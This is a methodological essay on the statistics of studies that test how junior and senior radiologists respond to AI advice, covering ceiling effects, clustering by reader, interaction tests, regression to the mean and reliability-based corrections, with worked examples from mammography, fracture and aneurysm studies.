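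Sometimes the senior readers don't change at all. Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, tested five doctors on 82 X-rays of children's hips, 26 of which showed a fracture. The two senior radiologists found 22 and 23 of the fractures alone, and the same numbers with AI. The three less experienced doctors found 19, 18 and 17 alone, and 22, 20 and 21 with AI. (The paper's counts and percentages for the healthy hips don't agree, so the fractures are the safer guide.)

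This interaction may not be real, even though a gain of zero is zero on every scale. The two seniors had missed only four and three fractures, and the AI missed five. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that small differences are very difficult to detect when scores are close to the ceiling, and that researchers shouldn't treat such a result as evidence of no effect. With so few missed fractures, AI could help senior radiologists in general even though it didn't help these two on these X-rays.

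### Easy images and rare diseases

If most of the cases in a set are easy, total scores can hide large differences between readers. Suppose everyone reads 60 of 100 images correctly, and on the other 40 a senior is right 90% of the time and a junior 60%. Their total scores are 96% and 84%, so a 30-point difference in accuracy on the hard images shrinks to 12 points overall. Images that nobody can read correctly shrink the difference in the same way.

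Real image sets contain many easy cases. In one set of mammograms, 30% of the cancers were found by all 50 readers, and in a large set of chest X-ray readings, unaided accuracy was about 90%.

When a disease is rare, overall accuracy can hide differences between juniors and seniors even if the diseased cases are hard. Suppose 20 women in a set of 1,000 have breast cancer. A junior detects 10 of the cancers and a senior 18, and each correctly clears 95% of the healthy women. The junior's overall accuracy is 94.1% and the senior's is 94.9%, although the senior found almost twice as many cancers. If half the women had cancer, the same two readers would score 72.5% and 92.5%.

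Researchers can avoid this distortion by reporting sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases a reader correctly clears) separately. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, junior residents, senior residents and consultants had similar unaided specificity, between 94% and 97%. The consultants were clearly better at finding cancers, with a sensitivity of 68.5%, compared with 56.9% for junior residents and 55.4% for senior residents.

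AI raised sensitivity by 4.7 points among junior residents, 8.7 among senior residents and 2.0 among consultants. The consultants could have gained more than 30 points, so the limit at 100% can't explain why they gained least. The senior residents gained most, and they had the lowest sensitivity to begin with, although they weren't the most junior group.

### Near-perfect scores

Scores close to 100% also cause problems for standard errors, which measure how much a score would vary by chance. The usual formula for a reader who gets a share *p* of *n* cases right is

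√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*].

For a reader who gets all 50 cases right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the reader were certain to get another 50 right. For a reader who gets 49 right, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 94% to 102%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. More suitable methods include an exact calculation, which gives an interval from about 93% to 100% for the perfect score.

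Converting each reader's score to log-odds does not solve the ceiling problem. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to drop the reader or adjust the score, for example by adding half a case to the counts of both right and wrong answers. A lucky answer also changes the log-odds more near the ceiling. Going from 48 to 49 correct answers out of 50 adds 0.71, while going from 30 to 31 adds only 0.08. A senior who happens to recognise one more image while using AI could therefore appear to have benefited greatly from it.

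A logistic regression on the individual answers is usually better than a comparison of converted scores, because it gives less weight to readers whose log-odds are very uncertain. But if a senior gets every case right both with and without AI, even the regression can't estimate how much AI would have helped her on harder cases.

### What researchers can do

The simplest check is to plot each reader's unaided accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy with AI on the vertical axis. Readers above the diagonal improved. Those near the top of the plot had little room to improve further. A horizontal line at the AI's own accuracy shows the accuracy readers would reach by copying it. The three spine surgeons would all lie close to that line, which group averages would hide.

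Researchers should also publish each reader's counts of right and wrong answers, separately for diseased and healthy cases and for right and wrong advice, so that anyone can calculate the results in both percentage points and log-odds. The choice of scale matters less if juniors benefit more on both, but if the two scales lead to different conclusions, researchers should state which one fits their question.

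The best way to avoid ceilings and floors is to choose cases of medium difficulty. Researchers can show a large pool of images to a few juniors and seniors who won't take part in the main study, then drop most of the images that nearly everyone or nearly no one reads correctly. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50% accuracy, so an average unaided accuracy of around 75% leaves room for accuracy to rise or fall. If juniors average 65% and seniors 85%, both groups can visibly gain from right advice and lose from wrong advice.

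Such a set will contain a larger share of difficult cases than a clinic sees, so doctors will make mistakes on it more often than they do in practice. A hospital that wants to estimate how many patients AI would help or harm should therefore weight the results by how often it sees each kind of case.

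## How much can a study with few readers show?

If six radiologists each read 100 scans, the study has 600 readings but only six people whose experience researchers can compare. Extra scans make the estimate of how those six respond to AI more precise, but they add little evidence about senior radiologists in general, because seniority varies only between people. If three of the six are junior, one unusually trusting junior makes up a third of her group however many scans she reads.

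Statisticians call each person's readings a cluster. Readings within a cluster tend to be alike, since a radiologist who trusts the AI on one scan will probably trust it on the next. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. In *Consequences of ignoring clustering in linear regression*, Ntani, Inskip and colleagues (2021) simulated data with known answers. They found that ignoring clusters made results look too precise when the explanatory variable differed more between clusters than within them. Seniority is the extreme case because it differs only between readers.

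Unlike experience, AI use can be compared within each radiologist, who can read both with and without it. *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials* simulated trials in which each therapist treated equal numbers of patients in both arms, and found that ignoring the clustering by therapist did no harm. A study can therefore be large enough to test an AI tool but far too small to test the effect of experience.

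### Twelve cases with wrong advice

Suppose a study includes 12 cases with wrong advice, and a reader's true error rate on such cases is 50%. Her score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 12), or about 14 percentage points, so she could easily get four or eight right instead of six.

Suppose the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, hardly more than luck would produce. The 95% interval for the difference between two groups of *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> readers extends on either side of the estimate by

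*t* × 15 × √(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>).

The multiplier *t* is close to 2 in large studies but larger when the spread is estimated from few readers. The last column of the table assumes that readers' true accuracy also varies by 15 points, which raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 20.

| Readers in the two groups | *t* | Interval if scores vary by 15 points | Interval if true accuracy varies by 15 points |
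|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 2.78 | ±34 | ±46 |
| 5 and 11 | 2.14 | ±17 | ±24 |
| 17 and 17 | 2.04 | ±10 | ±14 |

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had 5 very experienced and 11 inexperienced readers. The gap between the two groups under wrong advice was almost 26 points, which is wider than either interval for groups of that size. With three readers in each group, the same gap could easily have been due to chance.

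A real difference of 15 points would matter to a hospital, but a study with three readers per group would usually miss it. When such a study does find a significant difference, it will usually overestimate the size, often by a factor of two or more. To detect a 15-point difference four times out of five, researchers would need about 17 readers per group, even on the more favourable assumption about how much scores vary.

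### Why more cases don't make up for missing readers

*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* gives a formula for the standard error of an average effect in clustered data. A group's average score follows the same pattern. If *N* readers each read *n* cases, σ<sub>R</sub> is the standard deviation of true accuracy between readers, and σ<sub>e</sub> is the standard deviation of a single answer around the reader's own average, then

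standard error = √[σ<sub>R</sub>²/*N* + σ<sub>e</sub>²/(*nN*)].

More cases shrink only the second term. The table applies the formula to readers whose true accuracy averages 50% and varies by 15 points.

| Readers in the group | Cases per reader | Readings | True standard error | Standard error if readings were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 11.8 points | 8.3 points |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 9.1 points | 2.9 points |
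| 12 | 12 | 144 | 5.9 points | 4.2 points |

Twelve readers with 12 cases each give a more precise average than three readers with 100 cases each, with fewer than half as many total readings. With three readers, the standard error would not fall below 8.7 points no matter how many cases each one read.

Treating the readings as independent makes p-values too small, and the problem gets worse as researchers add cases. Suppose juniors and seniors are equally accurate on average, and a study compares three of each. A test that treats readings as independent should falsely report a significant difference 5% of the time, but it would do so about 16% of the time with 12 cases per reader and about 53% of the time with 100.

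Medical trials that assign whole hospitals to a treatment have the same problem. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* (Kahan, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed a trial of two blood transfusion policies, with 936 patients in six hospitals, three for each policy. Patients under the restrictive policy received 0.7 fewer units of blood on average. The p-value for this difference was below 0.001 when the analysis ignored which hospital each patient was in, but 0.12 when it compared the three hospital averages under one policy with the three under the other. The intraclass correlation in that trial was only 0.01, compared with 0.09 in the invented reader study.

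More sophisticated methods don't automatically solve this. Mixed-effects models, which allow each cluster its own random deviation from the average, gave false positives in over 8% of simulated trials with six clusters. Generalised estimating equations, another common method for clustered data, gave them in 18.5%. Both methods worked properly once Kahan and colleagues applied corrections for small samples. Comparing one average per cluster also worked properly, which in a reader study means calculating one score for each reader and comparing the scores.

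### Readers and cases both vary

The cases are a sample too. If one of the 12 wrong suggestions concerns an unusually obvious tumour, most readers will reject it and their scores will rise together. Recruiting more readers doesn't average this out, because they all read the same 12 cases.

Multi-reader multi-case analysis allows for both kinds of variation. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* sets out a widely used version, the Obuchowski–Rockette model. If θ<sub>*ij*</sub> is the measured accuracy of reader *j* under condition *i* (with or without AI), then

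θ<sub>*ij*</sub> = μ + τ<sub>*i*</sub> + *R*<sub>*j*</sub> + (τ*R*)<sub>*ij*</sub> + ε<sub>*ij*</sub>.

Here μ is the overall average and τ<sub>*i*</sub> is the average effect of the condition. *R*<sub>*j*</sub> is how far the reader is above or below other readers in general, and (τ*R*)<sub>*ij*</sub> is how far her response to the condition differs from other readers' responses. ε<sub>*ij*</sub> is error, which is correlated between readers because they see the same cases. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* shows that doubling the number of cases halves the variance of ε and leaves the variances of *R* and τ*R* unchanged.

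The model has no term for seniority, so researchers who want to study experience must add one. In each reader's gain from AI, μ and *R*<sub>*j*</sub> cancel, leaving the average effect of AI, the reader's own departure from that average, and error. Researchers must then test whether seniors' departures differ systematically from juniors', with only one departure per reader.

Researchers can instead treat the readers as fixed and draw conclusions only about the people who took part. *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* did this because it had only five observers. When the researchers reran the analysis with the observers as a random sample, the confidence intervals widened and some differences were no longer significant. A fixed analysis may be acceptable for a first look at image quality, but it is a poor basis for a claim about experience, because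 hospitals need findings that apply to residents and consultants beyond the few who were studied.

### Nine radiologists and ten false alarms

One of the most striking contrasts between junior and senior readers comes from a study with three readers per group. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested whether false alarms from a commercial AI program led radiologists to suspect an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. The readers were three residents with up to a year in neuroradiology, three qualified general radiologists, and three qualified neuroradiologists.

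Ten of the 20 brain scans contained a false alarm, a real mistake in which the software had marked a harmless feature such as a loop in a blood vessel. The other ten contained aneurysms that the AI had marked correctly. The readings with and without AI were at least four weeks apart. Before the readings, the researchers showed readers five examples in which the AI was right, to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

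Readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present) and could recommend a follow-up scan. The table shows their responses at the ten places where the AI raised a false alarm. Each group gave 30 ratings per condition. The p-values come from tests on the full range of ratings, not just the share rated 1.

| Group | Rated "certainly not present" alone | With the false alarm | p | Follow-up advised alone | With the false alarm |
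|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 (63.3%) | 7 (23.3%) | 0.002 | 10 | 22 |
| General radiologists | 18 (60.0%) | 14 (46.7%) | 0.18 | 11 | 12 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 (63.3%) | 19 (63.3%) | 0.59 | 11 | 9 |

Without AI, the three groups dismissed these harmless features almost equally often and advised almost the same number of follow-up scans. On this measure, then, starting with more correct ratings does not explain why the neuroradiologists kept more. Most other comparisons of juniors and seniors cannot rule out that seniors look more resistant only because they are more accurate to begin with.

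But the groups were not equally skilled in every respect. Without AI, residents found 69% of the aneurysms, compared with 97% for general radiologists and 94% for neuroradiologists. A resident may have rated an artery as clear because she overlooked the loop, whereas a neuroradiologist may have seen it and known it was harmless. The resident would then have had more reason to reconsider when the AI marked it. Residents also benefited from the AI's correct marks and found every aneurysm with its help.

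Many of the residents' changes may have reflected doubt more than wrong diagnoses. When only ratings of 3 or 4 counted as a diagnosis of an aneurysm, the residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). But a doubtful reader can still send a healthy patient for another scan, and residents advised more than twice as many follow-ups after false alarms. The neuroradiologists may also be less steady in a clinic than they were in the study. Some of the more experienced readers said they might follow up an AI finding in practice for legal reasons, even if they thought an aneurysm unlikely.

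The main weakness is the small number of readers. The researchers counted readings as their sample size, 2 × 9 × 20 = 360, and compared this with a required minimum of 208. Within each group, they tested 30 pairs of ratings as though they were independent, although the pairs came from three people and ten false alarms. They reported no test of whether the effect of false alarms differed between groups.

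The share of "certainly not present" ratings fell by 40 percentage points among residents and did not change among neuroradiologists. Whether this contrast is convincing depends on how the changes were distributed among the individual readers, which the group totals don't show. Both rows below would produce these averages.

| Falls for the three residents (points) | Falls for the three neuroradiologists (points) | p, comparing one score per reader |
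|---|---|---|
| 50, 40, 30 | 10, 0, −10 | 0.008 |
| 80, 20, 20 | 10, 0, −10 | 0.13 |

In the first row, all three residents were swayed. In the second, most of the difference comes from one resident who believed nearly everything the AI marked. A test that uses only the order of the readers' scores could not reach significance in either case. There are 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so even if every resident changed more than every neuroradiologist, the two-sided p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10, no matter how many scans they read.

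### Significant in juniors, not significant in seniors

The aneurysm researchers concluded that the false alarms strongly influenced inexperienced readers and that very experienced readers were resilient. They based the contrast on separate tests, one significant and the other not. In *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006), Gelman and Stern explained why this is a mistake.

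Suppose wrong advice lowers juniors' accuracy by 25 points and seniors' by 10, and each estimate has a standard error of 10. The drop is significant for juniors (p = 0.01) but not for seniors (p = 0.32). But the difference between the drops is 15 points, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. If advice affected both groups equally, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance nearly 30% of the time.

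The problem extends beyond results just on either side of p = 0.05. As Gelman wrote in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), two identical experiments could easily produce p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. These results differ by only 1.1 standard errors, even though the first looks like strong evidence and the second like none.

A non-significant fall among seniors also doesn't show that advice left them unaffected. In the example, the seniors' 95% interval runs from a gain of about 10 points to a loss of about 30, so they may have lost more than the juniors.

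An interaction test compares the two falls directly, and the published counts from the aneurysm study allow a rough one. The residents' share of "certainly not present" ratings fell by 40 points more than the neuroradiologists' (95% interval about 7 to 73) and by 27 points more than the general radiologists' (about −7 to 61). These intervals treat all the readings as independent. Ignoring that readers rated the same places twice tends to make them too wide, while ignoring the differences between readers tends to make them too narrow. Still, the study gives some evidence that residents were more easily swayed than neuroradiologists, but little that they were more easily swayed than general radiologists.

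Interaction tests need many readers. If half the readers are junior and half senior, the standard error of the difference between the groups' average responses is twice the standard error of the average response across all readers. To detect a difference as large as the average effect of the advice, researchers therefore need about four times as many readers as they need to detect the effect itself. A study with just enough readers to show that wrong advice does harm will usually have too few to show whether it harms one group more than the other.

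Researchers in other fields often skip the interaction test. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differed between males and females. Only 24% had appropriate statistical evidence for the claim. In over half (55.5%), the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated the different p-values as evidence of a difference between the sexes. In 9%, they claimed a difference even though their own interaction test had found none. Papers with these mistakes were cited about as often as the others, so a highly cited claim about junior and senior clinicians may be no better supported than a rarely cited one.

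### What can pooling repair?

Pooling many small studies may only partly make up for the shortage of readers. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, covers 34 studies. Half of them had five readers or fewer, and seven had only two. Many experience groups contained a single reader. The largest study with individual results by experience had 18 readers, but only four of them had at least ten years' experience.

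Pooling studies can separate the effect of seniority from a single reader's personal habits, which more scans cannot do. Each study must compare juniors and seniors on the same cases with the same AI. Suppose 13 studies each have one junior and one senior, and scores vary by 15 points within each level of seniority. Averaging the 13 differences would largely cancel out the readers' personal habits and give a 95% interval of about ±13 points, narrower than that of a single study with 5 seniors and 11 juniors.

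The review pooled each level of experience separately, which is a weaker method.

| Experience | Studies | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 7 | 62% → 77% | 88% → 91% |
| 5 to 9 years | 6 | 63% → 77% | 79% → 89% |
| 10 years or more | 10 | 77% → 85% | 88% → 93% |

With AI, sensitivity rose by 15 percentage points in the least experienced group and 8 in the most experienced. But different studies contributed to each group, so the groups may differ in their cancers, scans and AI tools as well as in their readers' experience. The estimates are also imprecise. For the least experienced group without AI, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 44% to 77%. The reviewers did not formally compare the changes between groups because the studies and their mixes of readers were too different. They called for new studies with several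 readers at each level of experience.

A meta-analysis normally gives more weight to studies with smaller standard errors. If those errors are calculated from the number of readings, a study in which one junior and one senior radiologist read 622 scans could outweigh one in which five juniors and five seniors read 100. Random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true result to vary between studies, partly corrects this because differences between individual readers then appear as differences between studies. A better solution is to obtain every reader's results and analyse them together, with the readers grouped by study.

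Pooling studies can't remove an error they all share. If seniors have higher unaided accuracy in every study, combining the studies gives a more precise estimate of a difference that may still come from accuracy. Many of the reviewed studies also had readers assess the cases first without AI and then with it, so remembering the cases could have inflated the apparent benefit. The review pooled accuracy over all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong about them. Its results therefore help show who benefits from an AI tool overall, but adding more readers to such studies would not show who resists the tool's mistakes.

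## Why do weaker readers seem to gain most even when the advice does nothing?

If a researcher tests every reader alone, splits them by score into a weaker and a stronger half, and compares what each half gains from AI, the weaker half will usually seem to gain more, even if nobody looks at the AI's answers. A researcher might choose this split because unaided accuracy measures skill directly, which makes it look like a better basis for grouping readers than seniority.

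Suppose each radiologist in a large group would get 80% right over thousands of similar cases. Each reads 30 cases alone and then 30 different cases with an AI that has no effect on anyone. Chance alone gives the first scores a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points. The lower half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, which is about 5.8 points here.

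| | First 30 cases, alone | Next 30 cases, with a useless AI | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half on the first test | 74.2% | 80% | 5.8 |
| Upper half on the first test | 85.8% | 80% | −5.8 |

Readers in the lower half had, on average, bad luck on the first test and ordinary luck on the second. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme score to be followed by a less extreme one. A researcher could easily mistake it for evidence that AI supports weak readers and distracts strong ones.

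When the AI's advice is wrong, the same luck makes weaker readers look more resistant to it. If wrong advice lowers everyone's accuracy by 10 points, the lower half seems to lose 4.2 points and the upper half 15.8.

Doctors have long known this problem from blood pressure trials. Bland (2004), in a talk on regression to the mean, gives figures for patients with mildly raised pressure who received only a placebo. Diastolic pressure fell by an average of 5.0 mm Hg in patients who started between 95 and 99, 7.4 in those who started between 100 and 104, and 9.2 in those between 105 and 109. Without the placebo group, a drug company could have claimed its pill worked best in the patients with the highest pressure. *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error increases and when researchers follow up only people selected by their first score.

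In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, only the less accurate of the two radiologists improved significantly with AI. The paper suggests a ceiling effect and differences in trust or confidence as explanations, but luck may also explain the result. The same pattern could have appeared if the more accurate radiologist had a lucky unaided session or the other had an unlucky one.

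### How steep is the false slope?

Researchers often plot each reader's gain against the same reader's baseline and fit a straight line. Let *T* be a reader's true unaided accuracy and *g* the true gain. The measured scores without and with AI are

*B* = *T* + *e*<sub>1</sub> and *A* = *T* + *g* + *e*<sub>2</sub>,

where *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> are luck. The measured gain is therefore

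*A* − *B* = *g* + *e*<sub>2</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub>.

The same luck, *e*<sub>1</sub>, raises the baseline and lowers the gain. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, call this overlap "mathematical coupling".

The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of gain and baseline divided by the variance of the baseline. Assume that the luck in one score is independent of the luck in the other, and that neither is related to readers' true accuracy or true gain. The expected slope is then

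[Cov(*g*, *T*) − Var(*e*<sub>1</sub>)] / [Var(*T*) + Var(*e*<sub>1</sub>)].

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between readers, or Var(*T*) / [Var(*T*) + Var(*e*<sub>1</sub>)]. The true slope is Cov(*g*, *T*) / Var(*T*). Substituting these gives

expected slope = (reliability × true slope) − (1 − reliability).

Suppose readers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points and each reader's baseline is measured on 30 cases. The reliability of measured baseline accuracy is then 25 / (25 + 53.3), or 0.32, where 25 is the variance in true accuracy and 53.3 is the sampling variance. If true gain doesn't depend on true baseline accuracy, the expected slope of measured gain on measured baseline is still −0.68, so a reader who scores 10 points lower at baseline seems to gain 6.8 points more on average.

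The false slope can hide a real relationship in the opposite direction. If stronger readers truly gain half a point more for each extra point of baseline accuracy, the expected slope is 0.32 × 0.5 − 0.68, or −0.52. If they gain half a point less, it is −0.84. Both slopes are clearly negative and too similar to distinguish in a small study. The expected slope matches the true slope only when the true slope is −1, as it would be if every reader copied the AI and so ended up equally accurate.

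The assumption of independent luck is most plausible when the two scores come from different cases on different days. If readers see the same cases twice, some of their luck carries over. For example, a radiologist who happens to have treated a patient with a rare tumour may recognise that tumour both times. If the luck in the two scores has a correlation of 0.5, the false part of the slope halves, to −0.34.

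Suppose readers give an answer, see the advice and can then revise their answer in the same sitting. If the AI is useless and nobody changes an answer, every reader's gain is zero, so there is no false slope between baseline accuracy and gain.

Grouping readers by title also avoids the false slope, because a radiologist's title doesn't depend on luck in the 30 test cases. The expected effect of luck is zero within each grade, so a useless AI gives juniors and seniors the same expected gain of zero. In a group of only three, the average luck still has a standard deviation of about 4 points, but it is no more likely to raise the scores of juniors than those of seniors. Grouping by test score can produce the false slope, because researchers use the same score to assign readers to groups and then subtract it to calculate their gains.

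### Why matching leaves much of the gap

Grouping clinicians by job title avoids the false slope but doesn't separate experience from skill. Researchers may therefore compare juniors and seniors who have the same unaided score, or control for that score in a statistical model. If the score comes from a short test, neither method removes all of the difference in skill.

Suppose true accuracy averages 70% among juniors and 85% among seniors, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each group. A junior and a senior each get 23 of 30 cases right, or 77%. Few juniors are truly that accurate, so this junior was probably lucky. By the same reasoning, the senior was probably unlucky.

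The best estimate of a reader's true accuracy is the group's average, moved towards the reader's score by a fraction of the gap between them. That fraction is the reliability of scores within the group, which is 0.26 for juniors and 0.37 for seniors, whose scores vary less by chance because their accuracy is closer to 100%. Although the junior and the senior have the same score, their expected true accuracies are therefore about 72% and 82%. These estimates still differ by about 10 points, compared with 15 between the group averages.

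Even if deference depends only on skill, this difference in true accuracy is enough to make seniority look protective. Suppose the share of correct answers that readers abandon falls by one percentage point for every extra point of true accuracy, and years in practice make no difference. In the matched pair, the senior's share will then be about 10 percentage points lower than the junior's. A researcher who believes the pair are equally skilled will credit those 10 points to experience.

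Matching can also create a difference in gain where none exists. If the same two readers take another test with a useless AI, the junior will score about 72% and the senior about 82%, so the junior will seem to have lost 5 points and the senior to have gained 5. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* reports simulations in which no true change took place. Adjusting for the measured starting level could still make a characteristic seem to affect change if it was associated with people's true starting level. High reliability did not necessarily prevent this.

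Comparing the average gains of seniors and juniors without any matching would have correctly shown no difference. Comparing their final scores after adjusting for their first scores gives a difference of about 10 points in the seniors' favour. Such disagreement between the two analyses is known as Lord's paradox, which Wheeler describes in *A Festschrift (blog post) for Lord, his paradox and Novick's prediction*.

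Bland recommends adjusting for baseline rather than analysing differences from it. This is good advice for a randomised trial, because any difference between the groups at the start is due to chance and both groups regress towards the same average. But juniors and seniors differ at the start for real reasons, so each group regresses towards its own average. Researchers who adjust for baseline here, as is standard in drug trials, may therefore find an advantage for seniors that doesn't exist.

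The problem occurs whenever researchers control for something they have measured badly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, give the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In their simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations, they still found a false association after adjusting for the ratings.

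Adding participants makes this worse, because a larger study detects the leftover association with greater confidence. Recruiting more radiologists helps with the shortage of readers in most comparisons of juniors and seniors, but making a 30-case baseline more reliable requires each radiologist to read more cases.

Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false findings are most common at moderate reliability and become rare when reliability is close to zero. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* drops the assumption that the characteristic of interest and the control are equally reliable, and concludes that this pattern is an artefact of that assumption. The correction matters for studies of experience because researchers can usually record a doctor's title almost without error. A less reliable measure of baseline accuracy then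 leaves more of the difference in skill unadjusted.

### How many cases are enough?

A longer unaided test reduces both problems. The table uses the same assumptions as before. True accuracy averages 80% in the reliability and false-slope columns, and juniors and seniors are 15 points apart in the last column. In every group, true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Cases read alone | Reliability | False slope if the true slope is zero | True gap between a junior and a senior with the same middling score |
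|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.16 | −0.84 | 13 points |
| 30 | 0.32 | −0.68 | 10 points |
| 60 | 0.48 | −0.52 | 8 points |
| 100 | 0.61 | −0.39 | 6 points |
| 300 | 0.82 | −0.18 | 3 points |

The row for 12 cases is relevant to studies of wrong advice. Researchers may want to match readers on how well they read the kind of case the AI gets wrong, and there may be only a dozen of those.

Reliability also depends on who takes the test. The same 30 cases have a reliability of about 0.59 in a mixed group of juniors and seniors, because the real differences between readers are large, but a reliability of only about one third within each grade. A paper that reports the overall figure will make matching seem to work better than it does.

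### Using different cases for the baseline and the gain

Even 300 cases leave some error, and few radiologists have time to read that many. Split sampling removes the false slope without such a long test by measuring a reader's baseline on one set of cases and the gain on others. For example, each radiologist could read 60 cases alone and 30 with AI. The first 30 unaided cases provide the baseline, and the gain is the score with AI minus the score on the other 30 unaided cases. Luck on the first set no longer affects the gain, so the expected slope is zero if the AI is useless. In the chest X-ray experiment with 140 radiologists, a false slope appeared when the baseline and the gain shared cases.

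To avoid giving up half of the unaided cases, researchers can leave out one case, calculate the baseline from all the others, use the omitted case to calculate the gain, and repeat this for every case.

Split sampling works only if chance errors in the two sets are unrelated. If a radiologist reads all 60 unaided cases after a night shift, fatigue will lower her score on both halves. She will seem to gain from AI if she uses it when she is rested. Chiolero and colleagues warn that repeated measurements made close together may share errors in this way. Bland advises collecting the second baseline measurement on a different occasion.

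A second limitation is attenuation, the shrinking of an estimated slope towards zero when the predictor contains error. With split sampling, the expected slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the baseline score. If readers truly gain half a point more for each point their baseline accuracy is lower, a 30-case baseline gives an expected slope of 0.32 × (−0.5), or −0.16. A study that finds no significant slope may have missed a real relationship. Attenuation also explains why split sampling cannot repair matching. A junior and a senior with the same score on a separate set of cases still differ in true accuracy by about 10 points.

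### Corrections that use reliability

Researchers correct for attenuation by dividing the slope by the reliability, so −0.16 / 0.32 recovers the true slope of −0.5. They must divide the standard error by the same number, so the correction makes the estimate larger in magnitude but no more statistically significant.

Researchers rarely know the reliability exactly. They can estimate it from the correlation between readers' scores on two equally long sets of unaided cases, or as the share of the variance in scores that remains after subtracting the variance expected from luck. Both estimates are imprecise in a study of 20 readers. In the 30-case example, the variance of the scores is about 78, with a standard error of about 25. Estimates of that variance one standard error too low and too high would give reliabilities of zero and 0.49.

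Chiolero and colleagues describe a related correction by Blomqvist, for studies that use the same baseline as predictor and as part of the gain. If *k* is the share of the variance in baseline scores that is due to error, or 1 − reliability, then

corrected slope = (measured slope + *k*) / (1 − *k*).

This is the earlier slope formula solved for the true slope. With a measured slope of −0.68 and *k* of 0.68, the corrected slope is zero, as it should be. Chiolero and colleagues tested the method on simulated body mass index data for 500 children, whose starting level and later growth had a true correlation of 0.6. On average, the method recovered the correct value, even when error made up half the variance. It also worked in their simulations when true changes varied widely, despite an objection they mention that it fails in such cases.

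Reader studies are usually much smaller than this simulation. With 20 readers, a 30-case baseline and a true slope of zero, the 95% interval for the corrected slope is the estimate plus or minus about 1.4. Such a study could not show whether weaker readers gain more, less or the same.

The corrected slope is also sensitive to *k*. If the true slope is zero and the correct *k* is 0.68, using 0.60 gives a corrected slope of −0.2, and using 0.75 gives about 0.3. Shared luck causes a larger error. If readers see the same cases twice and the luck in their two scores has a correlation of 0.5, the measured slope is −0.34, and the correction changes it to about 1.1. Stronger readers would then seem to gain much more, even though the AI did nothing.

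Researchers can also use reliability to improve the estimate for each reader, a method called shrinkage. A radiologist who scores 67% in a group that averages 80% was probably unlucky, so the method moves her estimate most of the way back toward the average, to about 76%. Researchers can also apply shrinkage to gains. If an AI has no effect on anyone, individual gains calculated from two sets of 30 cases will still have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and a hospital might wrongly conclude that some of its radiologists respond well to AI and others badly.

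Shrinkage requires researchers to choose which average to move readers' baselines towards. Using one average for juniors and seniors together would make juniors look too good and seniors too poor. Shrinkage also doesn't remove the luck that the baseline shares with the gain. Plotting gain against shrunken baselines from the same 30 cases would steepen the false slope from −0.68 to about −2.1.

For studies that adjust for baseline accuracy, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which explicitly include measurement error. If researchers cannot estimate reliability, they can repeat the analysis with a range of assumed values. A claim that seniority matters beyond skill is more convincing if it holds for every plausible value.

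*The new accounting for expected adjusted effect test* offers a simpler check. It calculates how large an effect would remain after adjustment if the confounder explained everything, and then tests whether the observed effect differs from that number instead of from zero. Let *r*<sub>SB</sub> be the correlation between seniority and measured baseline, *r*<sub>DB</sub> the correlation between deference and measured baseline, and λ the reliability of the baseline across all readers. The expected leftover effect is

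*r*<sub>SB</sub> × *r*<sub>DB</sub> × (1 − λ) / [λ × (1 − *r*<sub>SB</sub>²)].

If these values are 0.64, −0.46 and 0.59, which would fit the juniors and seniors above, the effect left after adjustment is −0.35 in standardised units, compared with −0.50 without adjustment. Skill alone could therefore fully explain an adjusted effect of −0.35 in a study.

### Oldham's method and control groups

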